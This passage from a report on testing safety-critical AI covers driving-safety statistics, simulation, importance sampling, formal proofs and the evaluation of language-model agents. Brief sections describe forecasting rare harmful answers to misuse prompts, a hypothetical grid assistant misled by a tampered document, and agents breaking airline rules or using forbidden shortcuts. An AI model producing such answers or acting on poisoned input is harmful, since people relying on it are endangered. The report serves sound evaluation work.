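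The company therefore starts with odds of 9 to 1 in its favour. To be 95% confident it needs odds of 19 to 1, so driving without a death has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. Driving 69 million miles without a death is enough, because cars that meet the goal almost always do so, while cars at the human rate have a 1 in 2.1 chance. That distance is a quarter of the RAND figure. A company that started only 10% confident would need 476 million miles.

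The method requires far more driving once people have died. The company with 90% initial confidence would need 79 billion miles to show a 20% improvement over human drivers after 43 deaths, which is the number expected over 5 billion miles at that improved rate. The company also can't use this prior to claim that its cars are better than the original goal, however long they drive without a death.

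The saving of about 200 million miles depends on the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A company's record with earlier products is weaker support than it looks. Under a formula in Littlewood and Strigini's paper, an evaluator with no prior knowledge needs eight successes in eight attempts to reach 90% confidence that the next will succeed. A success here would be a car known to cause no more than about one death in 9 billion miles, and establishing that for even one car would take billions of miles of evidence.

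### Counting near misses

Another way to shorten a test is to count something more common than the harm. American drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, so a test of injury rates needs about a seventieth of the driving. Near misses are even more common. The weakness is that converting injuries back to deaths relies on a ratio from human drivers. A self-driving car that rarely has minor collisions but sometimes fails to see a pedestrian at speed could cause far fewer injuries per death. Zhao and colleagues reject a different proxy, the falling trend in disengagements, as support for safety claims, though they think it is useful for planning.

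*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near misses doesn't by itself give the probability of a crash. Researchers estimate that probability with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest results in a set. They measure how many seconds two vehicles were from colliding in each encounter, fit a curve to the closest encounters, and extend it to zero seconds, which is a crash.

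In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested whether simulated near misses could predict crashes at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. For each junction, they simulated an hour of traffic five times with cars that followed simple programmed rules and five times with a model that had learned from more than 1,000 hours of recorded driving. Near misses from the learned model gave crash predictions in line with police records from 2021 to 2023, while those from the rule-based cars gave no meaningful predictions. Counting crashes directly in the learned simulation, without fitting a curve to the near misses, did not work either, probably because the recordings contained plenty of near misses but hardly any crashes.

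The result is encouraging, but five junctions over three years is a lenient test. A junction with five recorded crashes would have a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 3.9 crashes a year, and any prediction in that range would count as agreeing. Another limitation is that the study concerned human drivers. The extended curve is valid only if crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. A car that never detects a pedestrian may have no near misses of that kind before it hits one. Simulators that generate dangerous situations more often than they occur on real roads can help with such cases, if the designers have thought to include those cases.

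### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt it refuses today might get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a test set and studied how the highest probability grows as the number of prompts increases.

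Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts gets a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. That gives a probability of 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000. A developer who tried the original 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers. The factor need not be one half; the researchers estimate it by fitting a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, on suitably transformed scales.

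For the main experiment, a Claude model wrote many prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the true value. They tested two of Anthropic's 2024 models, both before and after safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse, the figure was 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

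The forecasts were wrong by an average factor of about 50, measured on a logarithmic scale. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by an average factor of 3,000 or more. A developer could use such a forecast as an early warning, but it would be poor support for a claim that a dangerous answer will never appear.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without generating any answers. In a smaller run with generated answers, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. They never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond the test set, whereas a popular service may handle billions of prompts. They also drew the test prompts and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when the first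 ones fail.

### Repeated cases and the wrong mix

All these calculations can go wrong if the trials are too similar. Suppose a team creates 30,000 driving tests by varying each of 300 situations in 100 small ways, such as changing the colour of a parked car. If all the versions of a situation pass or fail together, the team has effectively run only 300 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

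When versions of the same situation only partly resemble each other, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each situation and ρ is the correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 30,000 trials to the equivalent of about 2,750, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 900. If no trial fails, the team can't estimate ρ from the results because they are all the same, so it has to justify a value based on how it made the cases.

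Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined how a small doubt about independence affects an evaluator's confidence in a system. In one example, the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that successive results tend to match. In this worst-case calculation, confidence rises at first as tests without failures accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long perfect record could also mean that the tests were too easy or the oracle was missing failures. A team can reduce the doubt by, for example, planting known faults to see whether the oracle catches them, but not by running more of the same tests.

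A safety monitor in a car can brake needlessly or fail to brake when it should, but a log may record only that it "failed". Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that safety claims based on such records can be dangerously optimistic, even when evaluators make cautious assumptions to compensate for the missing detail.

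The trials also have to match the mix of cases in real use. Suppose a program reads 30,000 chest scans without a serious error, and 300 of them came from portable machines. By the rule of three, the error rate on portable scans could still be as high as 1 in 100. If a hospital takes 10% of its scans on portable machines, those scans could cause one serious error in every 1,000 scans overall, ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that the full test seemed to establish. The team could fix this by testing more portable scans, but only if it knew that the type of machine mattered.

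Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a company would need to drive to make the same safety claim in a second city. In their example, the company's cars had driven 69 million miles in the first city without a death. If the company is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for its cars, it needs another 19 million miles there. If it is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than in the first city, because its strong initial evidence applied only to the first city.

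## Testing with recorded data and simulation

Offline testing can supply the thousands or millions of trials that a safety claim needs if the recorded or simulated cases resemble real use. Recorded data cost less than any other source of trials, but they are also the easiest to misuse.

### Splitting the data and checking for leakage

How a team splits its recorded data between training and testing can matter more than the size of the test set. Suppose a team has 10,000 chest scans, five from each of 2,000 patients, and randomly assigns 80% of the scans to training. For any test scan, the chance that none of the patient's other four scans went into training is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The model has therefore trained on scans from nearly every test patient, and it can score well by matching a familiar ribcage or pacemaker to that person's diagnosis. The team can prevent this by keeping all of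 a patient's scans in the same set.

Hospitals can cause the same problem. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases and its scanners print a distinctive label in the corner of each scan, a model can do well by learning the label. The team can detect this by keeping every scan from some hospitals out of training and testing on them. It should also split the data by date, for example by training on patients up to the end of 2024 and testing on those from 2025, because in real use the model will always work on patients who arrived after its training ended.

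Leakage occurs when a model receives information during development or testing that would not be available in real use. For example, a test record for a sepsis alarm might include an antibiotic that a doctor ordered after recognising the sepsis, so the alarm would appear to predict something the doctor already knew. To prevent this, the team has to rebuild each record as it stood at the moment of the prediction. If a blood sample is taken at 8:00 but the laboratory reports the result at 11:00, the record for a 9:00 prediction should not include that result.

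The team can run some simple checks, such as searching for duplicate records and closely examining any single input that accounts for most of the model's accuracy. It can also shuffle the correct answers at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of inputs. The resulting model should do no better than guessing. If it does better, information about the test answers is getting into the training.

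Reusing the same test set is a slower form of leakage. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of a model, all truly 90% accurate, and tests each on the same 500 cases. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 92.5% on average, just by luck. The team can correct for this by holding back a last set of cases that nobody opens until the model is final.

### External validation

Even a carefully split dataset may come only from the organisations that built the model. External validation tests the model on data from places or times not used to build it. The team first freezes the model, including the threshold at which it raises an alarm, and sets the pass mark. At the new site, the team includes every eligible patient from a set period instead of a convenient selection. Clinicians then determine the correct answers without seeing the model's output.

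The results should cover calibration as well as accuracy. If the model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should turn out to have the disease. A model can rank patients correctly from low to high risk and still be badly calibrated. The frozen threshold will then produce too many or too few alarms.

If that happens, the team may want to adjust the threshold for the new hospital. This can be sensible, but the adjusted version needs a test on fresh cases, because the first set was used to adjust it. Performance often falls at new sites, so passing at one hospital is evidence only about similar hospitals.

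### When a good average hides a failing group

Suppose a hospital tests two versions of a sepsis alarm on 1,000 septic patients, 100 of whom have kidney failure. The hospital requires the alarm to flag at least 80% of septic patients.

| Septic patients | Flagged by version A | Flagged by version B |
|---|---|---|
| 900 without kidney failure | 828 (92%) | 855 (95%) |
| 100 with kidney failure | 55 (55%) | 40 (40%) |
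| All 1,000 | 883 (88.3%) | 895 (89.5%) |

Both versions pass comfortably, although version A misses nearly half of the patients with kidney failure. Version B misses even more of them, but a team that looked only at the bottom row would choose it because its average is better.

The same breakdown is useful for conditions such as the type of scanner, the time of day or the number of missing test results. Small groups need extra cases. If the test had included only ten patients with kidney failure and the alarm had flagged six, the 95% confidence interval would run from 26% to 88%, which is too wide to be much use. Checking many groups also makes chance findings more likely. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look worse by luck. Teams should therefore name the groups that matter before the test and treat differences in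 any other groups as tentative until they have checked them with new data.

### Replaying and altering events

Stored records work well for testing a program that reads scans, because its answer doesn't change the next scan. They work less well for driving software, because its decisions affect what the car's cameras record next. If the human driver in a recording braked for a cyclist but the software under test swerves, the recorded images no longer match the car's position. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality, and notes that a fixed recording cannot capture this feedback.

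The simplest kind of replay therefore only compares the software's decision at each moment with what the driver did. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version, in which a simulator starts from the recorded event, generates new sensor data as the car moves, and lets other road users react. Without those reactions, a recorded car following behind would keep to its old path and run into a test car that braked earlier than the original driver did.

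Engineers also collect events into scenario libraries and alter them, for example by making a car cut in closer or faster. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such a test, modelled on the human driving test, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. For the cut-in scenario, they described 11,701 real examples by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. They graded each combination by how hard the test car would have to brake, compared with how hard human drivers brake in such events, and left out trivial and impossible cases. They sampled the harder combinations most densely and ran each case three times. A car that collided in any run failed the scenario.

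The companion paper, *Part II* (2026), applied this approach to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed six of 14 scenarios. It never hit a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. A single score for all pedestrian scenarios would not have shown that difference.

The method's weak point is its assumption that a car which passes one case will very probably pass similar untested ones. The researchers' 95% confidence level depends on this, but learned systems don't always behave so consistently. The same study found a fault that left Autoware stuck in a roundabout only when another car was in one particular position relative to it. A grid of preset cases could easily have missed this fault.

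Hardware-in-the-loop testing replaces some of the simulation with real equipment, such as the car's own computer, which can reveal timing problems. If the software takes 50 milliseconds to react on a workstation and 200 on the car's computer, a car at 30 miles per hour travels an extra two metres before it brakes. The next step is to use the whole vehicle. The Michigan team drove a real Lincoln running Autoware on an empty track while a computer fed it the positions of simulated traffic. They also tested a Tesla against robotic platforms carrying a dummy car and a dummy child. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but even if those had been a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

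### Importance sampling

A library can show which situations a car handles badly, but it can't give a crash rate, because nobody encounters the library's cases in those proportions on the road. Simulating ordinary traffic would give a rate, but nearly all of the computing time would go on uneventful driving. Importance sampling solves this by making dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change:

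> estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ c(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of simulated trips and xᵢ is everything the other road users do on trip i. P is the probability of those actions in ordinary traffic, and q is their probability in the altered simulation. The ratio P/q is the trip's weight. The value of c is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 10,000, and the car crashes only during these cut-ins, in a tenth of them. The true rate is then one crash per 100,000 trips. A team simulates 1,000 trips and puts a dangerous cut-in on half of them, so it sees about 50 crashes. It weights each crash by the real frequency of cut-ins divided by their simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Seeing 50 crashes in ordinary traffic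 would take about five million trips.

The correction works only if q is above zero for every event that could cause a crash. It can also become unstable if the team misjudges which events are dangerous. If the car crashed once on a trip *without* a cut-in, that crash would have a weight of about 2, ten thousand times that of the others, and would raise the estimate two-hundredfold by itself.

Choosing q is therefore the hard part, especially on a long drive with dozens of vehicles that can each brake or change lanes at any moment. Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose q by learning when a nearby car should make a hostile move and with what probability (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*, 2023). Ordinary reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and reward, failed because so few moments were relevant to a crash.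 The researchers deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the rest.

On a simulated two-lane highway, with traffic altered to make crashes more likely, the test car crashed about once in 310 runs of 400 metres, compared with once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting the results to correct for the altered traffic, the two estimates of the crash rate agreed. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs instead of 190 million, or about 2,100 times fewer. For trips of 25 kilometres, it took about 940 times fewer. With a real car on two test tracks and simulated traffic around it, 156 and 117 runs were enough, compared with more than 20 million each in ordinary traffic, or over 100,000 times fewer. The method covered road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not conditions such as weather.

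Later work has applied the approach to whole urban routes. *Part II* estimated that Autoware crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier study, *TeraSim* (2025), had estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratio fell more because *Part II* used a higher human crash rate (3.00 per million miles instead of 1.86) than because its estimate for Autoware was lower. The method also found faults nobody was looking for, including the roundabout problem, which Autoware's developers then fixed.

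*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to small language models and estimates the probability of outputs as rare as one in a billion. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures what share of the range of possible situations is dangerous, without using traffic probabilities. This takes less data, but the result is not a crash rate, because a situation that arises daily counts the same as one that arises once a century.

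### Validating the simulator

Importance sampling estimates the crash rate in the simulation, which can differ from the rate on real roads. If real drivers make the dangerous cut-in on one trip in 2,000, rather than the one in 10,000 assumed in the example, the estimate will be five times too low, and simulating more trips will only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Errors in simulated sensors also distort the result. *Part II* gave Autoware the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so its crash rate includes no crashes caused by failing to detect one.

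Teams usually check the simulator's parts first, comparing its camera images, braking distances and road users with real ones. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) describes a public competition, run by Waymo, that tests simulated road users. The simulator starts from a recorded moment, generates 32 possible continuations, and is scored on how well they match what really happened. A good score mostly reflects ordinary driving, because recordings contain few crashes. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) criticises existing crash simulations for unrealistic behaviour and motion, and builds its scenarios from patterns in real crashes instead.

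Liu and colleagues' simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The researchers made simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby car, then adjusted how often they made each kind of error until the mix of crashes matched real statistics. Some of the agreement therefore shows only that the adjustment worked. A stronger check would use a city whose crash data weren't used in the adjustment, as in external validation of a model.

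The most direct check is to run the same scenarios in the simulator and on a track. Suppose a team does this with 200 scenarios:

| | Passes on the track | Fails on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 180 | 6 |
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 10 |

The simulator's results match the track's 95% of the time, but it misses six of the 16 real failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues call on researchers to publish the full table, because a missed failure creates false confidence, while a false alarm mainly wastes engineers' time. They also warn against judging a simulator by its appearance. Better images may not change the car's behaviour, but a small timing error can determine whether it stops in time.

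Paired runs can also correct an imperfect simulator. Luo and colleagues run some scenarios both for real and in simulation, then compare the simulated scores of those scenarios with the scores of a much larger simulated set. If the real runs happened to use easier scenarios than usual, the team can adjust the real average downwards. With a correlation of 0.9 between real and simulated scores and plenty of simulation, the variance of the estimate falls by 81%. The method estimates averages, and the researchers say rare extremes need separate tests. For this kind of correction, the best simulator is one whose error hardly varies, according to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026). A simulator that always overstates stopping distance by two metres is easier to correct than one that is right on average but erratic.

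### Breaking things on purpose

The equipment works in most recorded and simulated cases, so teams use fault injection to test what happens when it fails. They run a scenario normally, repeat it with one fault added, and check whether the system detects the fault and reaches a safe state within a set time.

Corrupted inputs include images from a muddy lens and a patient's weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms. A lost sensor is often easier to handle than a faulty one because the loss is obvious. A camera that keeps sending its last image, for example, can make a moving pedestrian appear to stand still. Testers also cut the network, for example while a driverless car is waiting for advice from remote staff, to see whether it parks safely or stops on a railway crossing. They also switch off services the system depends on. If a hospital's laboratory feed fails, a sepsis alarm should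 show that it has no current score instead of still displaying yesterday's.

Testing the model alone would miss many of these faults. The *Testing and Evaluation* guidance from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office links to separate test frameworks for models, integrated systems, the people who use them and whole operations.

A system with 20 possible faults has 190 pairs of faults and 1,140 groups of three, and each can occur at a harmless moment or halfway through a lane change. Teams can't test them all, so they usually prioritize faults that share a cause, such as two sensors failing because they use the same power supply. Fault injection also doesn't measure how often faults occur, so that figure has to come from records of real use. If a car loses its connection once in 1,000 hours of real use, and one loss in 50 ends in a dangerous stop in tests,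 the rate is one dangerous stop per 50,000 hours.

### What formal proof adds

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, including those nobody thought to test. The best-studied example involves an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a system that gives unmanned aircraft turn instructions to avoid collisions. The original design stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five options from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

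*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method for proving statements about these networks. Each network has 300 units, and each unit either passes on its input (on) or outputs zero (off). Knowing which units are on reduces the network to linear equations that a computer can solve, but there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex uses the permitted range of inputs to rule out one state for many units, and tries both states only for the rest.

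The software proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined set of cases where the other aircraft is directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network gave advice inconsistent with the original table, and it ran out of time on another property. It used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs weren't fully rigorous. Verification tools have become much faster since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists tools that settled individual questions about these networks in a few seconds.

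Each of these proofs covers a single piece of advice, so they don't show that an aircraft following the advice second after second will avoid a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that it would. They made generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, instant obedience and another aircraft that flies straight. Working backwards from every possible near-collision, their program usually found a route to one within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path and the system turned it back into that path.

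The researchers proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to a version of the networks that rounds its inputs to a grid, and it checks for collisions once a second. Just below that speed range, at 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision with the original networks.

Random testing would probably have missed this case. When the two aircraft were also closing vertically, as they were here, batches of 1.5 million simulations contained an average of 0.07 near-collisions each, so most batches had none. A batch with none would have been evidence of a low failure rate in the simulated mix of encounters, but could not have shown that near-collisions were impossible.

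Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, show how to prove that a neural network controller stays safe for an unlimited time. They start from a set of permitted actions that mathematicians have already proved safe under the laws of motion, such as braking early enough to stay behind the car in front. Then they prove the network always picks a permitted action. For networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend, the method proved safety in some scenarios and produced a complete list of the unsafe regions in others.

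A proof's usefulness depends on how accurately it describes the world. If the sensors report the wrong distance or the pilot responds late, the theorem remains true but may no longer apply. The method also requires a precise statement of what to prove. Engineers can write "turn if the other aircraft is near and straight ahead" in numbers, but nobody can write down which arrangements of a million pixels show a pedestrian.

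### Infrastructure that cannot be stopped

An operator can't take a city's power grid out of service to see how new software handles a failed transmission line. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK* that research on AI security often assumes offline evaluation and controlled test environments, while infrastructure runs continuously, has short windows for testing and depends on old equipment.

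Testing usually starts with replay, in which a grid operator feeds recorded data, such as last summer's measurements, to software that recommends actions and compares its advice with what the control room did. As with cars, the recording can't show what would have happened if the operator had followed different advice. If the software would have switched off a line that stayed on, a simulator has to calculate where the power would have gone. This part of the simulation can be accurate because engineers understand the physics of power flow much better than the habits of drivers. The behaviour of customers' equipment, automatic protection devices and control-room staff is harder to reproduce, and a year of records may not include any major failures.

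Engineers next connect real control equipment to a simulated grid. A protection relay, which disconnects a line when it detects a fault, receives artificial voltages and currents and responds as it would in a substation. The team can simulate short circuits, delay messages or feed the software false readings without cutting off anyone's power. Water engineers can use a physical replica. The Singapore University of Technology and Design built a small working treatment plant, SWaT, on which researchers can stage attacks and faults.

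Tests in the replica should include the staff too. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that gives grid operators plausible but unsafe switching advice because someone has tampered with a document it consults. A team could plant such a document in a training control room and record how many operators follow the advice under time pressure. The team would also have to update the replica whenever the live grid gained a new line, relay setting or software version, and repeat any test that the change could affect.

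## Testing systems built on language models

A sepsis alarm either goes off or doesn't, so a tester can mark each result right or wrong. A language model's text is harder to mark because two quite different answers may both be acceptable, a fluent answer may leave out the one fact that mattered, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. Testing is harder still with an agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a database search or an ordering system. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) point out in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that tools turn a model's mistakes into actions. If a chatbot misreads a dose, a doctor may notice before prescribing, but an agent with access to the prescribing system may already have sent the wrong order to the pharmacy.

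### Testing the configured system

Evaluators often quote results for a model, but staff use a configured system that includes the model, its standing instructions, its tools and permissions, and the control software that passes its requests to the tools and returns the results. Performance can vary widely with the control software, so the model's name is not enough to predict it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested a coding model called Devstral-2 on 500 real software problems. It solved 63.5% of them on average with one control program and 34.9% with another.

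An agent that can change patient records needs different tests from one that can only read them, even if the two are otherwise identical. The team should record the whole configuration, including permissions, so that it notices when a change, such as a vendor replacing the model, calls for new tests.

Tests of single replies miss problems that build up over time. In a literature review, Kasneci and Kasneci describe systems that pass every single-reply test but become unsafe over a long exchange. A system with a memory can also store a false statement and later retrieve it as fact. For example, a hospital's AI assistant might record a patient's statement that they have no allergies, then rely on that record days later, after a laboratory test has found an allergy. To catch these problems, the team has to test whole conversations over several sessions and check what the agent changed as well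 as what it wrote.

### From use cases to scenarios

Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, set out a way to turn real work into test scenarios. People who know the work first fill in a worksheet describing the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the likely benefits and harms, and the measures of success. "Users" includes people who never operate the system but are affected by it, such as loan applicants. The researchers discussed the worksheet with 17 experts from the American financial sector, who supplied six use cases, including call-centre support and reports of suspicious transactions.

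A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then expanded these into 107 scenarios in three steps. It first wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions. Next it added the users, outcomes, benefits, risks and measures for each scenario. Finally it wrote a detailed story and an objective for the tester. Two researchers checked the scenarios, and the team reviewed the output of each step before starting the next, so that the model would not build a detailed story on an unrealistic idea.

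The researchers have not yet run any AI system on these scenarios or formally tested their checklist for judging scenario quality, so nobody knows whether the method finds more failures than simpler methods do. All six use cases were internal to the companies, although mistakes that reach customers may do more harm. Human reviewers can spot an unrealistic scenario more easily than a missing one, so a team should add cases from incident reports and complaints.

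Each scenario also needs a standard for judging the answer. For *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians develop 25 scenarios for agents that review hospital records, and applied each to 30 real patients, for a total of 750 cases. In one scenario, the agent must decide whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The clinicians counted it as an injury if creatinine, a waste product in the blood, rose by at least 0.3 milligrams per decilitre or to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline.

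The agent can answer yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". If nobody tested the patient's blood in those 48 hours, the right answer is "lack of data". If the patient was already on long-term dialysis, the usual thresholds don't apply and the right answer is "medically ambiguous". Such cases test whether the agent reports that it can't answer yes or no. The researchers deliberately chose many difficult cases, so the scores don't estimate how often an agent would be wrong in a normal week.

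### Running each scenario many times

If a system succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that it succeeds every time is pᵏ. With p = 80% and five attempts, these are 99.97% and 33%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that a large gap between success on one attempt and success at least once reveals solutions that a system can produce, but not consistently. The chance of at least one success may matter most to a programmer who can check five drafts and keep the one that works, but a hospital whose agent places orders needs to know the chance that every attempt succeeds, because a single wrong order can hurt someone.

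The same arithmetic applies to a series of different tasks. A system that succeeds at 99% of tasks has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 independent tasks. To have a 99% chance of completing all 100, it would need to succeed at 99.99% of tasks. The steps within one task are rarely independent, because an agent may notice and correct an early mistake or may base later steps on it.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation in 60,000 runs. They tested three coding models, each with two control programs and two settings for randomness, and ran every combination ten times on the 500 problems. The results for two of the combinations were:

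| Model | Average for one attempt | At least once in five attempts | Every time in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of solving each problem, it would have solved 88% of them at least once in five attempts and only 0.5% every time. The real figures are much closer together because the model nearly always solved some problems and nearly always failed others. The runs still differed with randomness set to zero, partly because of tiny rounding differences in the computation. For a given combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6 percentage points, so a single run could easily make one system look better than an equally good one.

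A steady average can also hide erratic results on individual cases. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent's overall quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet it passed only 15 of the cases in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16. In an extreme example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, even though the researchers reset the software before each run.

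Five runs are enough to reveal this kind of inconsistency but not to show that a system is reliable, because five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests writing pass criteria as a share of runs, such as success in at least 95%. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets that criterion in a single scenario takes 59 runs without a failure. A team with limited time could run every scenario a few times, then the most dangerous ones many more times.

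Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether agents are becoming more reliable. They tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made some tools fail. Accuracy improved considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and hardly at all on the research tasks.

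One of the study's measures, consistency of outcome, is (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, the measure makes sense only alongside accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

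Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions contained typos and abbreviations like those in ordinary messages. A hospital should therefore test an agent with requests written the way its nurses type them. The newest models broke fewer of an airline's rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. These results come from only two sets of tasks, with one control program for each, and a language model judged the rule violations.

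### Grading the answers and checking the grader

A good agent can score badly if the answer key is wrong. The airline test had 50 tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Rules are the most reliable way to grade questions with a definite answer, such as whether the agent booked the right flight or cited a record that exists. Experts can judge less definite answers, but their time is expensive, so evaluators often use another language model instead. Chatrath and colleagues used rules where they could and a model for questions such as whether a cited note supports a claim.

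Models also produced most of the reference verdicts. Three models applied the clinicians' full criteria to each of the 750 cases, and the majority verdict became the reference. All three agreed on 556 cases and two agreed on 183. Clinicians decided the 11 cases where all three differed.

Clinicians then checked a sample of 70 majority verdicts and agreed with 64 (91%), including all 46 unanimous ones but only 18 of the 24 on which the models had split. If the other split cases are similar, clinicians would disagree with about 46 of the 183. The 16 systems in the study scored between 65.3% and 76.1%, so errors in the key could easily change the order of two systems with similar scores.

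Experts also disagree with each other. Two clinicians who judged the same 25 cases gave the same verdict on 80% of them, and each agreed more closely with the reference than with the other clinician. Their agreement with the reference is limited evidence that it is correct, because they read reports by the three models that produced it instead of searching the patient records. If all three models had overlooked a blood test, the clinicians would probably have missed it too. Two of the three models were also among those tested.

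To check an automated grader, a team should ask experts to mark a sample of answers without seeing the grader's marks. Simple agreement can be misleading. If 2% of answers are dangerous, a grader that passes everything will agree with the experts 98% of the time and catch nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

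A grader that agrees with the reference verdicts no more often than chance has a kappa of 0, and a perfect one has a kappa of 1. The reference verdicts in the clinical study had a kappa of 0.87. The sample should contain many dangerous answers, and the team should report missed dangers and false alarms separately. The team should also have the grader mark some answers twice, because a model's marks can vary like its other outputs.

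A system may reach the right answer for a bad reason. Clinicians in Chatrath and colleagues' study listed forbidden shortcuts, such as treating the time a doctor ordered a procedure as the time it took place. That shortcut gives the right answer unless the procedure happens hours late. Counting only correct verdicts reached without such shortcuts lowered the systems' scores by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points and changed their ranking. Every system was also more likely to give a definite answer when it should have withheld one than to withhold one when the record was clear.

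### The inattentional gap

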